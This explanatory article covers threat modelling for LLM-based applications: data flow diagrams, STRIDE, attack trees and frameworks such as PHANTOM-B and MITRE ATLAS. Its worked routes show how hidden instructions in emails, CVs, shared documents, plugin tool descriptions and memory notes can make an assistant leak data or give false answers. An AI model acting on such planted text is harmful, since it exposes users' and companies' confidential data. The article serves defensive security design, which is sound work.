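# Using threat models and adversarial testing to decide which parts of an AI system get security review first

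## What is a threat model of an AI system, and why should it steer security review?

A threat model is a structured description of what a system does, who might attack it, how they might do it, and what harm could result. Engineers draw one up while they design or change a system, often before they write the code, and usually as a diagram with a list of possible attacks. Adam Shostack, who led the design of Microsoft's threat-modelling tool, defines threat modelling as "a collection of techniques for proactive security analysis of systems".

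Engineers now apply threat modelling to AI systems, especially applications built around a large language model (LLM), a program that continues a piece of text one fragment at a time. These applications have many more parts than a plain chatbot, and few organisations have enough people to examine every part closely. Reviewers can use a threat model to decide which parts to examine first and why. They can then check that decision against the results of adversarial testing, in which a team attacks its own system.

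### The parts of an LLM-based system

An LLM-based system is an application that combines a large language model with other software, data and services, and each separable part is a component. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists parts including the model, prompts, safety policies, retrieval software, memory, tools and plugins, monitoring, and the people who operate the system.

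Some of these words have a narrower meaning here than in everyday use. The context is all the text the model receives in one call. Retrieval means searching a store of documents and adding the results to the context. Memory is the notes that the application saves from one conversation and brings into later ones. A tool is a function the model can call to read data or to act, such as by sending an email or running code. A plugin is a package, often from a third party, that adds tools to a system. Many plugins connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is the program that supplies the tools.

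One example is a company assistant that reads an employee's incoming email, searches the company's shared documents, keeps notes in memory, files tickets through a third-party plugin and can send email.

Suppose the employee asks it to find out whether a supplier has confirmed a delivery date for some laptops, to file a ticket if the date is later than the contract allows, and to email the outcome to a manager. Ordinary code receives the request and assembles the context: the developers' standing instructions, a description of each tool, any relevant notes from memory, and the employee's words. It passes all of this to the model as one run of text. The model also returns text, in this case a tool call, which gives the name of a function and the values to run it with (here, a search of the mailbox for this supplier). The application runs the search, adds the supplier's email to the context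 and calls the model again. The model then calls for a search of the shared documents, which adds a passage of the contract to the context. Next it writes a ticket, which the application hands to the plugin, and then an email to the manager. Finally, the model writes a reply to the employee, and the application may save a note about the delivery date for next time.

The model never touches the mailbox or the ticket system directly. It produces text, and the surrounding software acts on that text with whatever permissions the developers have granted. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang argue that this changes the security problem, because a model that only emits text can misinform or offend, while one with access to files, email and databases can turn bad text into an action. By the last call, the context also holds words written by the developers, the employee, the supplier, the colleagues who drafted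 the contract and the plugin's vendor, all in one sequence.

### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Conventional software can keep commands separate from the data they work on. The standard example is SQL, the language programs use to query databases. For decades, attackers have typed fragments of SQL into web forms and got careless websites to run them, which is called SQL injection. Parameterised queries prevent this by passing the visitor's input to the database separately from the command, so the database engine can never treat the input as a command.

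An LLM has no separate slot for data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C traces the problem to how the models work. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), predicts a likely next token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The developers' instructions and a stranger's email go through the same computation. Developers can train a model to give their own instructions priority, mark outside text as data, or run a detector over it. David C argues that these measures impose a distinction between instruction and data on a technology that has none. They make an attack less likely to work, but they don't provide a barrier comparable to the parameterised query.

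Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text to the model (direct injection) or plant it in material the model will read, such as a web page, a document or the result of a tool call (indirect injection). David C gives an example of indirect injection in a recruiter's system that scores CVs. An applicant with no access to the system hides an instruction in the CV to approve the application, and the model may act on the instruction instead of assessing it. Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, mentions a harmless example on his own firm's website, a request in a page comment that any LLM summarising the page praise his training courses.

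The planted text can influence the system without looking like a command. Shostack imagines an expense-approval system that receives, along with a claim, a story about a grandmother who found it wiser to approve her employees' irregular expenses than to argue. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases would miss the story, yet it could make approval more likely. David C warns against such filters because an attacker can always find another wording.

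Prompt injection overlaps with jailbreaking, and people often confuse the two. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "jailbreaking" only for getting a model to break its safety rules, for example to give dangerous advice. An injected instruction may not break any such rule. For example, "Forward this message to the following address" is an ordinary request that is harmful because of who made it.

Shostack calls prompt injection "currently unsolvable", and David C thinks it may never go away in the way that SQL injection largely has. These are the judgements of experienced practitioners, not proofs, but a team designing a system today has to plan as if they are right. David C suggests treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a program with high privileges that someone with lower privileges tricks into using them. If an attacker can confuse the model,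 the damage can be as bad as if the attacker held the model's tools directly. David C takes a rule of thumb from an exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing text from some party should have only that party's privileges while it does so.

Prompt injection can't be traced to a faulty line of code that a programmer can correct, as SQL injection can. A reviewer can still establish who can put text into the model's context, what the tools can do once the model has been misled, and which checks in ordinary code stand between that text and the tools. A threat model records these facts about how the parts of the system fit together.

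### Threats, risks, reviews and tests

Vulnerability, threat and risk need to be kept distinct, though security writers use the words loosely. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang define a vulnerability as a weakness in a system's design, implementation, integration or operation that someone can exploit or set off by accident. A threat is a harmful event that a vulnerability makes possible. Risk combines likelihood, exposure and impact. In the recruiter's system, the vulnerability is that the model may treat part of a CV as an instruction and that nothing afterwards checks the score. The threat is that an unqualified applicant gets an interview by deceit. The risk depends on how many applicants would try it, how easily their files reach the model and how much a wasted interview costs. The risk would be far greater if the model could also make job offers. Shostack + Associates' *The Ultimate Beginner's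 Guide to Threat Modeling* points out that some security specialists also use "threat" to mean the attacker.

A trust boundary is a line in a system diagram between parties or components that are trusted to different degrees. The CV crosses one when the applicant submits it to the company's software. Storing the file on the company's own server doesn't make its text more trustworthy, because the applicant wrote it.

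In a security review, people closely examine a component's design, code, permissions and settings. In adversarial testing, a group called a red team deliberately attacks its own organization's system to learn where it fails. A successful test attack proves that a route to harm exists, but it may reveal little about the cause or what else the same weakness allows. A failed attack shows only that those particular attempts did not work at that time. Review can find the cause, as well as weaknesses that no tester thought to try, but it takes skilled people a long time, and a reviewer cannot predict from the code how a model will respond to a cleverly worded email.

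### The four questions

*Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) divides threat modeling into four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether the team has done a good job. Shostack says these questions underlie the methods that industry broadly agrees on.

A team answers "What are we working on?" by describing the system, usually with a diagram of the components, the data that moves between them and the trust boundaries that data crosses. If the system includes an LLM, the description has to cover where each piece of the context comes from and what each tool can do.

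Asking "What can go wrong?" produces a list of threats. Checklists help, such as STRIDE, a long-established mnemonic for threats to software in general, and Shostack's PHANTOM-B, a counterpart for the LLM parts. The listed threats are conjectures at this stage, and adversarial testing is first used to sort them. A successful attack shows that a threat is real, and a good red team will also find threats that nobody had listed.

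Most of the work of security review comes after that list is made and before the team can answer "What are we going to do about it?" Someone has to open the component, learn why the attack works and judge which change would stop it. The change may be a narrower permission, a human approval step or a code fix. The team may also decide to accept the risk or drop the feature. David C advises that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining prompt-injection risk may be a poor use for an LLM.

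Testing helps again in answering the question "Did we do a good job?" The red team repeats its attacks on the changed system and tries new ones, since a real attacker would not stop after the first refusal. Reviewers also check that the diagram still matches the system, because a plugin may have been added after it was drawn.

The four questions don't determine which component to review first. Without a threat model, teams tend to set the order by whichever issue turned up most recently. Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling* argues that a team that starts from the architecture can concentrate on its most important systems instead of responding to "random" issues from penetration tests (attacks by hired testers) or compliance checks. The firm sells training in threat modelling, so it has an interest in the claim, but the reasoning is sound because a test can only find faults where somebody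 decided to test.

### Why review needs a ranking

The organisations that catalogue software flaws can no longer treat them all equally. Publicly recorded flaws are numbered in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, used to aim to analyse every one for its National Vulnerability Database, adding details such as a severity score. Submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024. In April 2026 it dropped that aim and began analysing the flaws that meet its priority criteria and listing the others as "lowest priority". It acknowledges that the criteria may miss some important flaws.

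Loupia (2026), in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*, reported in mid-November that the number of security flaws recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000, more than double the total for all of 2025. The figure comes from the security company VulnCheck, which says researchers found most of these flaws with the help of AI.

Attackers exploit very few published software flaws. In the first half of 2026, VulnCheck added 495 flaws to its list of those known to be exploited, equal to 1.4% of the flaws published in the same months (Garrity, 2026, *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*). The ratio had been 2.7% in late 2023. It fell because the number of published flaws grew faster than the number exploited, with increases of 45% and 10% over the previous six months. Flaws that AI had helped to find were exploited no more often than the rest, with 14 of 1,061 (1.3%) known to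 have been exploited.

Going by these figures, a team working through flaws in order of arrival would spend nearly all its time on ones that nobody is known to be attacking. The 1.4% is not the chance that attackers will ever use a given flaw, because the 495 include flaws published in earlier years, and many of the flaws published in 2026 have not had time to attract an attack. Garrity notes that evidence of exploitation often surfaces months or years later. Defenders can't simply wait for that evidence, because in 23% of the cases on the list, exploitation had begun on or before the day the flaw was published.

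CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, reached the same conclusion in June 2026, when it ordered federal agencies to fix high-risk flaws quickly and defer the others. CISA ranks flaws by how exposed the affected machine is, whether attackers already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage a successful attack would do.

These figures and rules cover all software. Only 28 of Garrity's 495 exploited flaws were in AI products, a group that includes model-building tools, gateways and agents. A catalogue of numbered flaws is also little help in assessing how one company has connected the parts of its own system. An overly broad email permission, or a document folder that too many people can write to, is that company's design decision and will normally never receive a CVE number. A team can still rank by exposure and damage, which it can work out from its threat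 model, but it has no record of past exploitation. Adversarial tests are the nearest substitute, since they can show that an attack works on this system, though not how likely anyone is to attempt it.

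## How is a threat model of an LLM-based system built?

To rank components by exposure and damage, a team first has to describe both. It lists what it wants to protect, draws a diagram of the system, marks the trust boundaries and states what each likely attacker can do. It then lists the threats to each element of the diagram, combines them into attack routes and records its assumptions. The steps overlap because the team often finds a threat late and has to go back and correct the diagram.

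### Assets

Assets are the things an attack could damage. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* advises teams to start with assets and to include intangible ones, such as users' trust and the integrity of the context and of the system's actions. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) surveys attacks on LLM agents, systems in which the model chooses actions and software carries them out. It adds credentials and computing resources to the list, since an attacker can run up a large bill.

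The company assistant's assets include the mailbox, the shared documents, the notes in memory and the access tokens for the mail and ticket services. They also include the employee's reputation, because everything the assistant sends goes out from the employee's account, and the correctness of the assistant's answers, because the employee acts on them. For example, an employee who is wrongly told that the contract allows another month won't chase the supplier.

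Microsoft also suggests asking which actions the system should never take. For example, the assistant should never send mailbox contents outside the company without the employee's approval.

### The data flow diagram

A data flow diagram has four kinds of elements. An external entity is a person or outside system that the team doesn't control. A process is running code that acts on data, and a data store keeps data. A data flow, drawn as an arrow, shows data moving between the other elements.

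Even modest systems produce crowded diagrams. *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2025) models an assistant that answers questions from patients and doctors. Its diagram has five entities, seven processes, four stores and 33 flows. *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems* (Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) diagrams a small company's system that reads customers' emails and writes market reports. That diagram has two entities, ten processes, seven stores and 27 flows.

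It can be hard to decide how to draw the model itself in the diagram. Nagaraja and Bahsi considered a data store but chose a process, because the model actively handles requests and they ran it on their own infrastructure. The choice matters because analysts often use an element's type to decide which threats to consider. If the model had been drawn as a store, analysts working this way would not have considered impersonation or excessive privileges. If Nagaraja and Bahsi had reached the model through a provider's API (a connection to someone else's servers), they would have drawn it as an external entity, with impersonation and missing records as the main concerns. But a provider-hosted model is just as vulnerable to a planted instruction as one on the company's own servers, so a team that draws it as an external entity has to look for injection on the arrows leading to it.

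In the company assistant, the external entities are the employee, outside correspondents, the plugin's vendor and the people who edit shared documents. The processes are the model, the mail tool, the document search, the ticket plugin and the application that assembles the context and carries out tool calls. The stores are the mailbox, the shared documents, the memory and the vendor's ticket database.

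A hurried diagram would show one arrow from the application to the model, labelled "prompt". That arrow combines text from people the company trusts to very different degrees. Microsoft calls the software that assembles the prompt "a first-class security boundary" and urges teams to map the system as it really operates, because design documents tend to simplify it. For the assistant, that means splitting the arrow by origin:

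| Text in the context | Who can influence it |
|---|---|
| Standing instructions | The company's developers |
| Request | The employee |
| Email | Anyone who knows the employee's address |
| Passages from shared documents | Anyone with edit rights, including guests from other firms |
| Tool descriptions and results for tickets | The plugin's vendor, and anyone who can write in a ticket |
| Memory notes | Anyone whose text was in the context when the assistant saved the note |

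### Trust boundaries in use

Nagaraja and Bahsi drew eight trust boundaries. Four enclosed the user, the health-records platform, outside services such as a translator, and the orchestrator (the software that plans and runs tasks). The other four enclosed the LLM, the outside repository that supplies new model versions, the software that manages those versions, and the logs. They treated every flow across a boundary as suspect and assumed that components inside the same boundary could trust one another.

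Examining only the flows that cross a trust boundary saves a lot of work on a diagram with 33 flows, but it can miss threats in an LLM-based system. The diagram's orchestrator boundary encloses a store that holds users' prompts and data from outside services. When the planning software reads from that store, the flow crosses no boundary, even though a stranger may have written the text.

Text crosses a boundary again when it leaves the model. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), a source-code audit of the software that runs LLM agents, distinguishes the prompt builder, where attackers' text can enter the context, from the tool dispatcher, which turns the model's output into actions. Each is guarded by different code. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend treating the model as an "untrusted code generator" whose output the application must validate before executing it. In the company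 assistant, a supplier's email crosses the inbound boundary when the mail tool puts it in the context, and a request to send a message crosses the outbound one. A team that marks only the inbound crossing is likely to focus on filtering emails and forget to restrict where the assistant can send messages.

### What an attacker can write, read and call

"A hacker" is too vague to analyse. A capability statement records what a particular attacker can write to, read and call before the attack begins. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish an outsider with no special access, someone who controls content that the agent reads, a supply-chain attacker who compromises a component, an insider, and someone who has taken over a connected service. Three statements cover the likeliest attackers on the company assistant:

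| Attacker | Can write | Can read | Can call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside correspondent | Emails to the employee | Messages sent to their own address | None of the assistant's tools |
| Guest or colleague with edit rights | Files in some shared folders | Those folders | None of this employee's tools |
| Plugin vendor, or someone who controls its server | The ticket tool's description and results | Everything the assistant puts in a ticket | The vendor's own ticket service |

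The "can read" column matters because an attacker can steal data only if they can read what the assistant discloses. A guest who can plant a file can mislead the assistant, but to steal the employee's email, the guest also needs some way to receive the text. The last column shows which permissions an attacker could use only through the assistant.

An administrator of the application could read the mailbox without using the LLM. The team may rely on the company's ordinary access controls to address this insider threat if it records that decision in the threat model.

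### STRIDE, letter by letter

Once the team has settled on the diagram and the attackers, it looks for threats. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* describes how analysts use STRIDE to check each element of the diagram for six kinds of threat. *STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) matches each kind with the security property it violates.

S stands for spoofing, which defeats authentication by impersonating someone or something. A stranger might write to the employee under the manager's name, or set up a server that the application mistakes for the ticket vendor's. The model cannot verify a sender's identity from the name alone, so ordinary code has to verify it.

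T is for tampering, the unauthorised modification of data or code, which violates integrity. Someone could change the assistant's answer by altering the delivery date in the stored contract, without modifying the assistant itself.

R is for repudiation, which means denying an action. It threatens non-repudiation, the ability to prove who did what. Because the assistant sends mail from the employee's account, an employee who says "I didn't send that" may be right. A log that records only the account name doesn't show whether the employee or the assistant sent the message. Investigators also need the context that led the model to request the message.

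I is for information disclosure, a breach of confidentiality. The assistant might quote a salary document to an outsider. It might also show the document to an employee if the document search runs with broader permissions than the employee has.

D is for denial of service, which harms availability. An attacker could send huge attachments, or text that leads the model into a long series of tool calls. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call attacks that run up the bill "Denial of Cash". These attacks can do harm even if the service stays up.

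E is for elevation of privilege, or gaining capabilities without authorisation. Shostack gives the classic example of a remote internet user who runs commands. Here, an outside correspondent elevates their privilege by sending an email that gets the assistant to search the mailbox, which is an example of the confused deputy problem.

In the STRIDE-per-element variant, analysts consider only the threat types that usually apply to each kind of element. They check external entities for spoofing and repudiation, and data flows for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service. They check data stores for the same threats as data flows, plus repudiation, and processes for all six STRIDE threat types.

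### What STRIDE found in the healthcare system

Nagaraja and Bahsi used this variant on their healthcare assistant. Their published analysis works through one element of each kind:

| Element | Threats found |
|---|---|
| User (entity) | Spoofing through stolen or reused passwords and infected machines; repudiation through missing audit trails, altered logs and shared accounts |
| User to web application (flow) | Tampering through direct prompt injection or interception; disclosure through eavesdropping, or questions that draw out patient data the model has memorised; denial of service through flooding |
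| Orchestrator's data store (store) | Tampering with data and its labels; repudiation through deleted logs; disclosure through weak access control or encryption; denial of service through floods and costly queries |
| LLM (process) | Spoofing by fake model updates or an impersonated planner; tampering by direct and indirect prompt injection; repudiation through altered logs; disclosure of patient data, including through malicious scripts in displayed output; denial of service through costly prompts; elevation of privilege through weak access controls |

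They also considered the repository that supplies new model versions, but only for spoofing and repudiation. They left its other threats to the supplier's contract.

Many of these entries would appear in a threat model of any web application that holds medical records. Attackers can use these ordinary weaknesses to prepare an LLM-specific attack, for example by stealing a doctor's password and then injecting a prompt through the doctor's account. A team that looked only for new kinds of attack would miss the password theft.

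Prompt injection appears twice, once on the flow from the user and once in the model. Nagaraja and Bahsi note that security staff would normally filter the input, while data scientists would train the model to resist injected instructions, and that these teams often work separately. The elevation-of-privilege entry for the LLM covers access controls around the model, but not an outsider who steers the model into misusing tools it is allowed to call. That misuse is the larger worry for the company assistant.

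### Where STRIDE fits badly

Nagaraja and Bahsi classify prompt injection as tampering, but the term fits poorly because the attack doesn't require anyone to modify data. An email with a hidden instruction can come from its real sender, arrive unaltered and pass a digital signature check. *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* keeps the tampering category but splits it in two, one for the prompt side and one for the execution side. *ASTRIDE* (2025), a threat-modelling platform for AI agents, instead adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to agents, such as prompt injection and unsafe tool calls.

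The label matters because analysts may not think of the attack without it. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied three threat-modelling methods designed with AI in mind to the system that reads customers' emails. They compared the results with the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications, a list of threats that security practitioners maintain. The method based on STRIDE did not identify prompt injection, although the system's job is to read messages from outsiders. The other two identified it in all four processes the researchers examined.

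All three methods missed the same five of the nine categories that applied: supply-chain weaknesses, excessive agency (giving the system more power to act than it needs), unsafe handling of output, leakage of the system's instructions, and misinformation. For the company assistant, a malicious ticket plugin would be a supply-chain weakness, and an overly broad email permission would be excessive agency.

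The test covered only one system. The researchers also matched threats to categories themselves and left out doubtful matches, so a category with no match may still have had a threat that almost fit. Still, the omissions affected people who needed the help. One of the seven developers who reviewed the results called prompt injection "a real eye-opener".

Variable output also makes STRIDE harder to apply, because its categories suggest a yes-or-no judgement about each threat, but the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Microsoft advises teams to consider ranges of behaviour, including rare and severe failures. Suppose a planted email has a 1% chance of succeeding each time the model reads it, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 of them has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A team should therefore not remove a threat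 from the list because a single attempt failed.

STRIDE also splits an attack into separate entries under separate elements of the system. For example, a single email might lead to elevation of privilege at the mail tool, disclosure from the mailbox and a dispute over who sent the message. AI-specific checklists such as PHANTOM-B, ATLAS and MAESTRO can supply threats that STRIDE omits, but someone still has to connect the entries into an attack path.

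### Joining threats with attack trees

An attack tree puts the attacker's goal at the top and works down to the steps and conditions that would achieve it. The attacker needs only one branch under an OR node but every branch under an AND node. The lowest nodes, called leaves, are single steps or conditions that a reviewer can investigate.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems*, returned to their healthcare system because threats listed by component gave little idea of the eventual harm. They set three attacker goals: to intervene in medical procedures, to leak health records and to disrupt the service. Their published tree for the first goal has five main branches:

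- prompt injection
- mismanaged LLM sessions, in which an attacker takes over a session or corrupts what it remembers
- errors in the orchestrator, including malicious tasks and poisoned memory
- tampering with the model
- interception of the user's web session

In the prompt-injection branch, the attacker first needs a way to get text to the model. A hijacked account, an infected machine, a malicious user, a stolen API key or an intercepted connection is enough, so these sit under an OR node. Poisoning the model is harder because it requires access to the training data, a system that is still being retrained, and weak data filtering. These sit under an AND node, so removing any one blocks the attack.

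Nagaraja and Bahsi divide each attack into preconditions, execution and final impact. For indirect injection, the precondition is that the system passes outside material to the model without cleaning it. During execution, an attacker hides an instruction in a source the system trusts. The final impact could be that the system recommends a drug that is dangerous to the patient. Poisoning the medical knowledge base depends on the same precondition, so one change could hinder both attacks. A list arranged by component would tend to obscure this shared precondition.

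The researchers derived four risks from the tree and scored each by multiplying its likelihood by its impact, both rated from one to five. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness scored highest, at 20 (4 × 5), followed by corrupted medication advice at 16, unauthorised procedures at 12, and mixing up patients' information at 9. They based the likelihood of misdiagnosis on its easiest attack path, direct prompt injection, because an attacker would not choose a harder one. The scores are the researchers' judgements. They had not attacked a running system, and they planned to consult clinicians and security specialists later.

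A follow-up paper, *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), adds defences to the trees, along with an ordered AND for steps that must happen in sequence. It also scores each step by how easily an attacker could carry it out. An OR node takes the highest score among its branches, since the attacker picks the easiest. An AND node, ordered or not, takes the lowest, since the hardest step limits the attack.

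Their small worked example has two alternative ways to gain a foothold, rated 2.8 and 1.6, followed by a step rated 2.1. The foothold takes the higher of its two ratings, 2.8, and the whole path takes the lower rating of its two steps, min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. Making the 1.6 foothold harder would not lower the path's rating, because the attacker would use the other one. Closing the 2.8 foothold would lower it to 1.6.

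Taking the minimum across an attack's steps is useful for comparing paths, but the result is not a probability. If an attack needs two independent steps that each work half the time, it succeeds a quarter of the time. The minimum is still one half, and would be the same for ten such steps.

Across the trees for all three goals, many threats converged on a few dominant paths and shared choke points. A choke point is a good candidate for early review because a control there can interrupt several attacks. This finding comes from one modelled system, but a team can look for the same pattern in its own trees.

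### Four routes through the company assistant

The assistant's diagram and capability statements lead to four routes, labelled A to D. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (Ferrag, Tihanyi and colleagues, 2025) lists more than thirty techniques for attacking LLM agents, including retrieval poisoning and attacks through MCP, so the routes through documents and plugins are plausible.

**Route A: an incoming email leads the assistant to send mailbox contents out.** The attacker, an outside correspondent, puts an instruction in an email to an employee. When the employee asks for a summary of the day's mail, the mail tool adds the email to the model's context, and the instruction crosses the boundary between the outside world and the company's assistant. The model follows the instruction and requests a mailbox search, then an email to the attacker. The application carries out both requests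 with the employee's permissions, so confidential correspondence leaves the company under the employee's name.

As an attack tree, Route A has four conditions under an AND node. The planted text must enter the context, the model must follow it, the mail tool must be able to read messages other than the current one, and the application must allow sending to an outside address without asking the employee. The company can't remove the first condition without giving up the email feature, and training can only make the second less likely. The last two depend on permissions and ordinary code, which a reviewer can inspect and a developer can change.

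**Route B: a planted shared document corrupts the assistant's answers.** The attacker is a guest or colleague with edit rights, or someone who has stolen one of their accounts. They add a document that looks like the current supply contract but gives a later delivery deadline. The document search puts a passage from it into the context, where it crosses the boundary between everyone who can edit the folder and the employee who relies on the answer. The assistant reports that the laptops will arrive on time and files no ticket, so the company may miss its chance to hold the supplier to the real deadline.

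In Route B, the model does what the employee asked, but it uses false evidence from the document. The document needs no hidden instruction, so a detector that looks for injected commands would find nothing. Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that this kind of corruption can be silent and may take effect only much later. The planted contract, for example, does no harm until somebody asks about the delivery date.

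**In Route C, the ticket plugin's tool description leads the assistant to read and leak documents.** The attacker is the vendor, or someone who has gained control of the vendor's MCP server. The application puts the tool's description into the context on every call, so a planted instruction reaches the model even when the employee's request has nothing to do with tickets. The instruction leads the model to search the shared documents and copy passages into a ticket, as if the ticket service required them. The application then sends the ticket through the plugin to the vendor's server. The description crosses the boundary with the vendor on the way in, and the documents cross it on the way out. The harm is that confidential documents leak through what looks like a normal ticket. A rule against sending email to strangers would stop Route A but has no effect on this attack.

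**Route D: a planted memory note changes later actions.** The attacker is again an outside correspondent, although anyone whose text the assistant reads could attempt this. An email leads the model to save a note, perhaps giving a new address for a certain supplier. In a later conversation, the application loads the note alongside the employee's real preferences. The attacker's text has then crossed the boundary into a conversation that appears to contain no stranger's words. The assistant now sends messages meant for the supplier to the attacker, even if the employee has deleted the original email. An investigator who reads only the later conversation will see a routine message sent to an address from memory.

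All four routes pass through the code that assembles the context. Routes A, C and D also require the application to carry out a harmful tool call, so all three can be blocked at the code that executes tool calls and its permissions. Route B can do damage through a wrong answer alone, so a review limited to tools that take actions would miss it.

### Recording assumptions

No team can examine every possible threat, so teams rely on assumptions to rule some out. *A descriptive study of assumptions in STRIDE security threat modeling* (Van Landuyt and Joosen, 2021) examined 640 assumptions from 96 threat models of the same document-delivery system. Master's students produced 91 of the models, and security experts produced the other five. The students used 58% of their assumptions to exclude threats, and the experts used 74% of theirs. Only about 9% of all the assumptions referred to an attacker,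 explicitly or implicitly.

Van Landuyt and Joosen judged 39 of the students' 602 assumptions implausible, and one of the experts' 38. One implausible assumption was that delivery reports contained nothing useful to attackers, although the reports showed who had received and read a document. Most participants were students working on conventional software in a two-and-a-half-hour session, so the error rates may not apply to professional teams. If anything, the experts used assumptions to narrow the analysis even more heavily than the students did.

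The two healthcare studies show how such an assumption can exclude a threat from the analysis. In the STRIDE study, Nagaraja and Bahsi left out poisoned training data because they assumed that nobody would fine-tune the model (train it further on new data) and that the supplier's contract covered the original training data. In the goal-driven study, they allowed for fine-tuning and identified model poisoning as a path to medical harm.

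A similar mistake could remove Route B from the company assistant's threat model. Suppose a project manager has given a supplier's staff edit rights to one of the shared folders, but the team draws one boundary around the whole company and records the shared documents as internal and trusted. The flow from the document search into the context then crosses no boundary, so nobody lists a planted document as a threat. The red team doesn't test for one and reports no failures in the document search, so reviewers put that component at the bottom of their list.

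The assumption that "our own software writes the memory" would hide Route D in the same way. The software does save each note, but the words in the note may come from elsewhere.

Van Landuyt and Joosen describe Shostack's template for recording assumptions, in which a team notes the impact if the assumption is wrong, whom to consult and who is following it up. For the shared documents, the team could write that only employees can edit the folders the assistant searches. If that is wrong, an outsider can corrupt the assistant's answers by Route B. The team would consult the administrator of the document system, and the assistant's lead developer would follow up before each release. The team can check this assumption before anyone designs an attack by reading a list of accounts with edit rights.

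## How do the main threat frameworks differ, and can the modelling be automated?

STRIDE misses some threats to LLM-based systems, and several newer frameworks are meant to cover them. PHANTOM-B is a set of prompts about the language model's role in a system. MITRE ATLAS catalogues attackers' techniques. MAESTRO divides a system into layers, and the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications lists common kinds of failure.

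The frameworks direct analysts to different parts of the same attack. Route C, in which the ticket plugin's description leads the company assistant to leak documents, is a useful test because it involves the vendor's server, the model, the document search and the ticket tool. An analyst who overlooks one of these may send reviewers to the wrong component.

### PHANTOM-B: prompts about the language model

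Shostack published PHANTOM-B in July 2026 for teams that call an LLM, whether they run it themselves or use a provider's. It does not cover threats to the companies that train models. The name comes from the initials of eight threats, which a team could apply to the company assistant like this:

| Prompt | A question about the company assistant |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Who can put instructions into the text the model reads? |
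| Hallucination | What happens if the model invents a contract term? |
| Anthropomorphization | Are the developers expecting the model to obey "never share documents" as a person would? |
| Non-explainability | Could the team establish why the assistant sent a particular email? |
| Training issues | Could someone have planted material in the model's training data? |
| Over-reliance | Which actions does the assistant take without anyone checking? |
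| Missing security engineering | Has the team handled passwords, permissions and logs as carefully as in other software? |
| Biases | Does the assistant describe some suppliers less favourably for no good reason? |

Some of these can affect security even though they look like quality problems. For example, a team that trusts the model to follow instructions may write a prohibition into them and skip the permission check. Shostack doubts that telling a model not to do something reliably makes it less likely to do it. He also cites research in which about 250 documents planted in the training data were enough to poison models of widely varying sizes. A company that only calls a model can't clean its training data, but it can consider this risk when choosing a model.

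Shostack intends the eight items as prompts for finding specific threats, so analysts don't need to argue about which heading a threat belongs under. He left out defences because they change faster than threats do.

For Route C, the first prompt leads an analyst to the tool description if the diagram shows it as a separate input. Shostack also suggests asking whether the team controls what data the LLM can access and where that data can go, which covers both the document search and the ticket. PHANTOM-B doesn't cover the vendor's server or how the company approves plugin updates. Shostack expects teams to apply STRIDE to the whole system as well. A team that skipped that step could find the leak without examining how the description changed.

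### MITRE ATLAS: a catalogue of techniques

ATLAS comes from MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, and has the same structure as ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks. A tactic is what the attacker wants to achieve at some stage, such as getting data out, and a technique is a way of achieving it. The July release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) defines 16 tactics. According to CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, 14 come from ATT&CK and two, gaining access to a model and preparing an attack on it, are specific to AI.

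The ATLAS catalogue is growing quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) listed 66 techniques and 33 case studies in September 2025. By May 2026, there were about 101 techniques and 57 case studies, according to CyberDefenders. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases and expanded its coverage of agents. A team should therefore record which release it used.

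Each technique also has a maturity rating of Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, based on the evidence that it works. Feasible means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. For example, MITRE rates searching journals and conference papers as Feasible, acquiring public datasets as Demonstrated, and the broader technique of acquiring public AI artifacts (such as software, data or model settings) as Realized. Cunningham and Dotter recommend filtering by maturity to prioritise threats. The rating can help a team choose between otherwise similar threats, but it describes the technique in general, so a technique with only laboratory evidence may still be easy to use against a particular company's assistant.

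MITRE ATLAS covers Route C in more detail than the other frameworks do. The attacker might begin by finding out what tools an agent has, which ATLAS calls *Tool Definitions*. *AI Agent Tool Poisoning* covers the altered description, including for tools connected through MCP. The assistant then runs a document search that the vendor could not run directly (*AI Agent Tool Invocation*), and the search gathers confidential passages (*Data from AI Services*). Finally, the attacker hides the stolen data in the inputs of an apparently legitimate action (*Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation*). MITRE's examples include emails and customer records, and a ticket would work in the same way.

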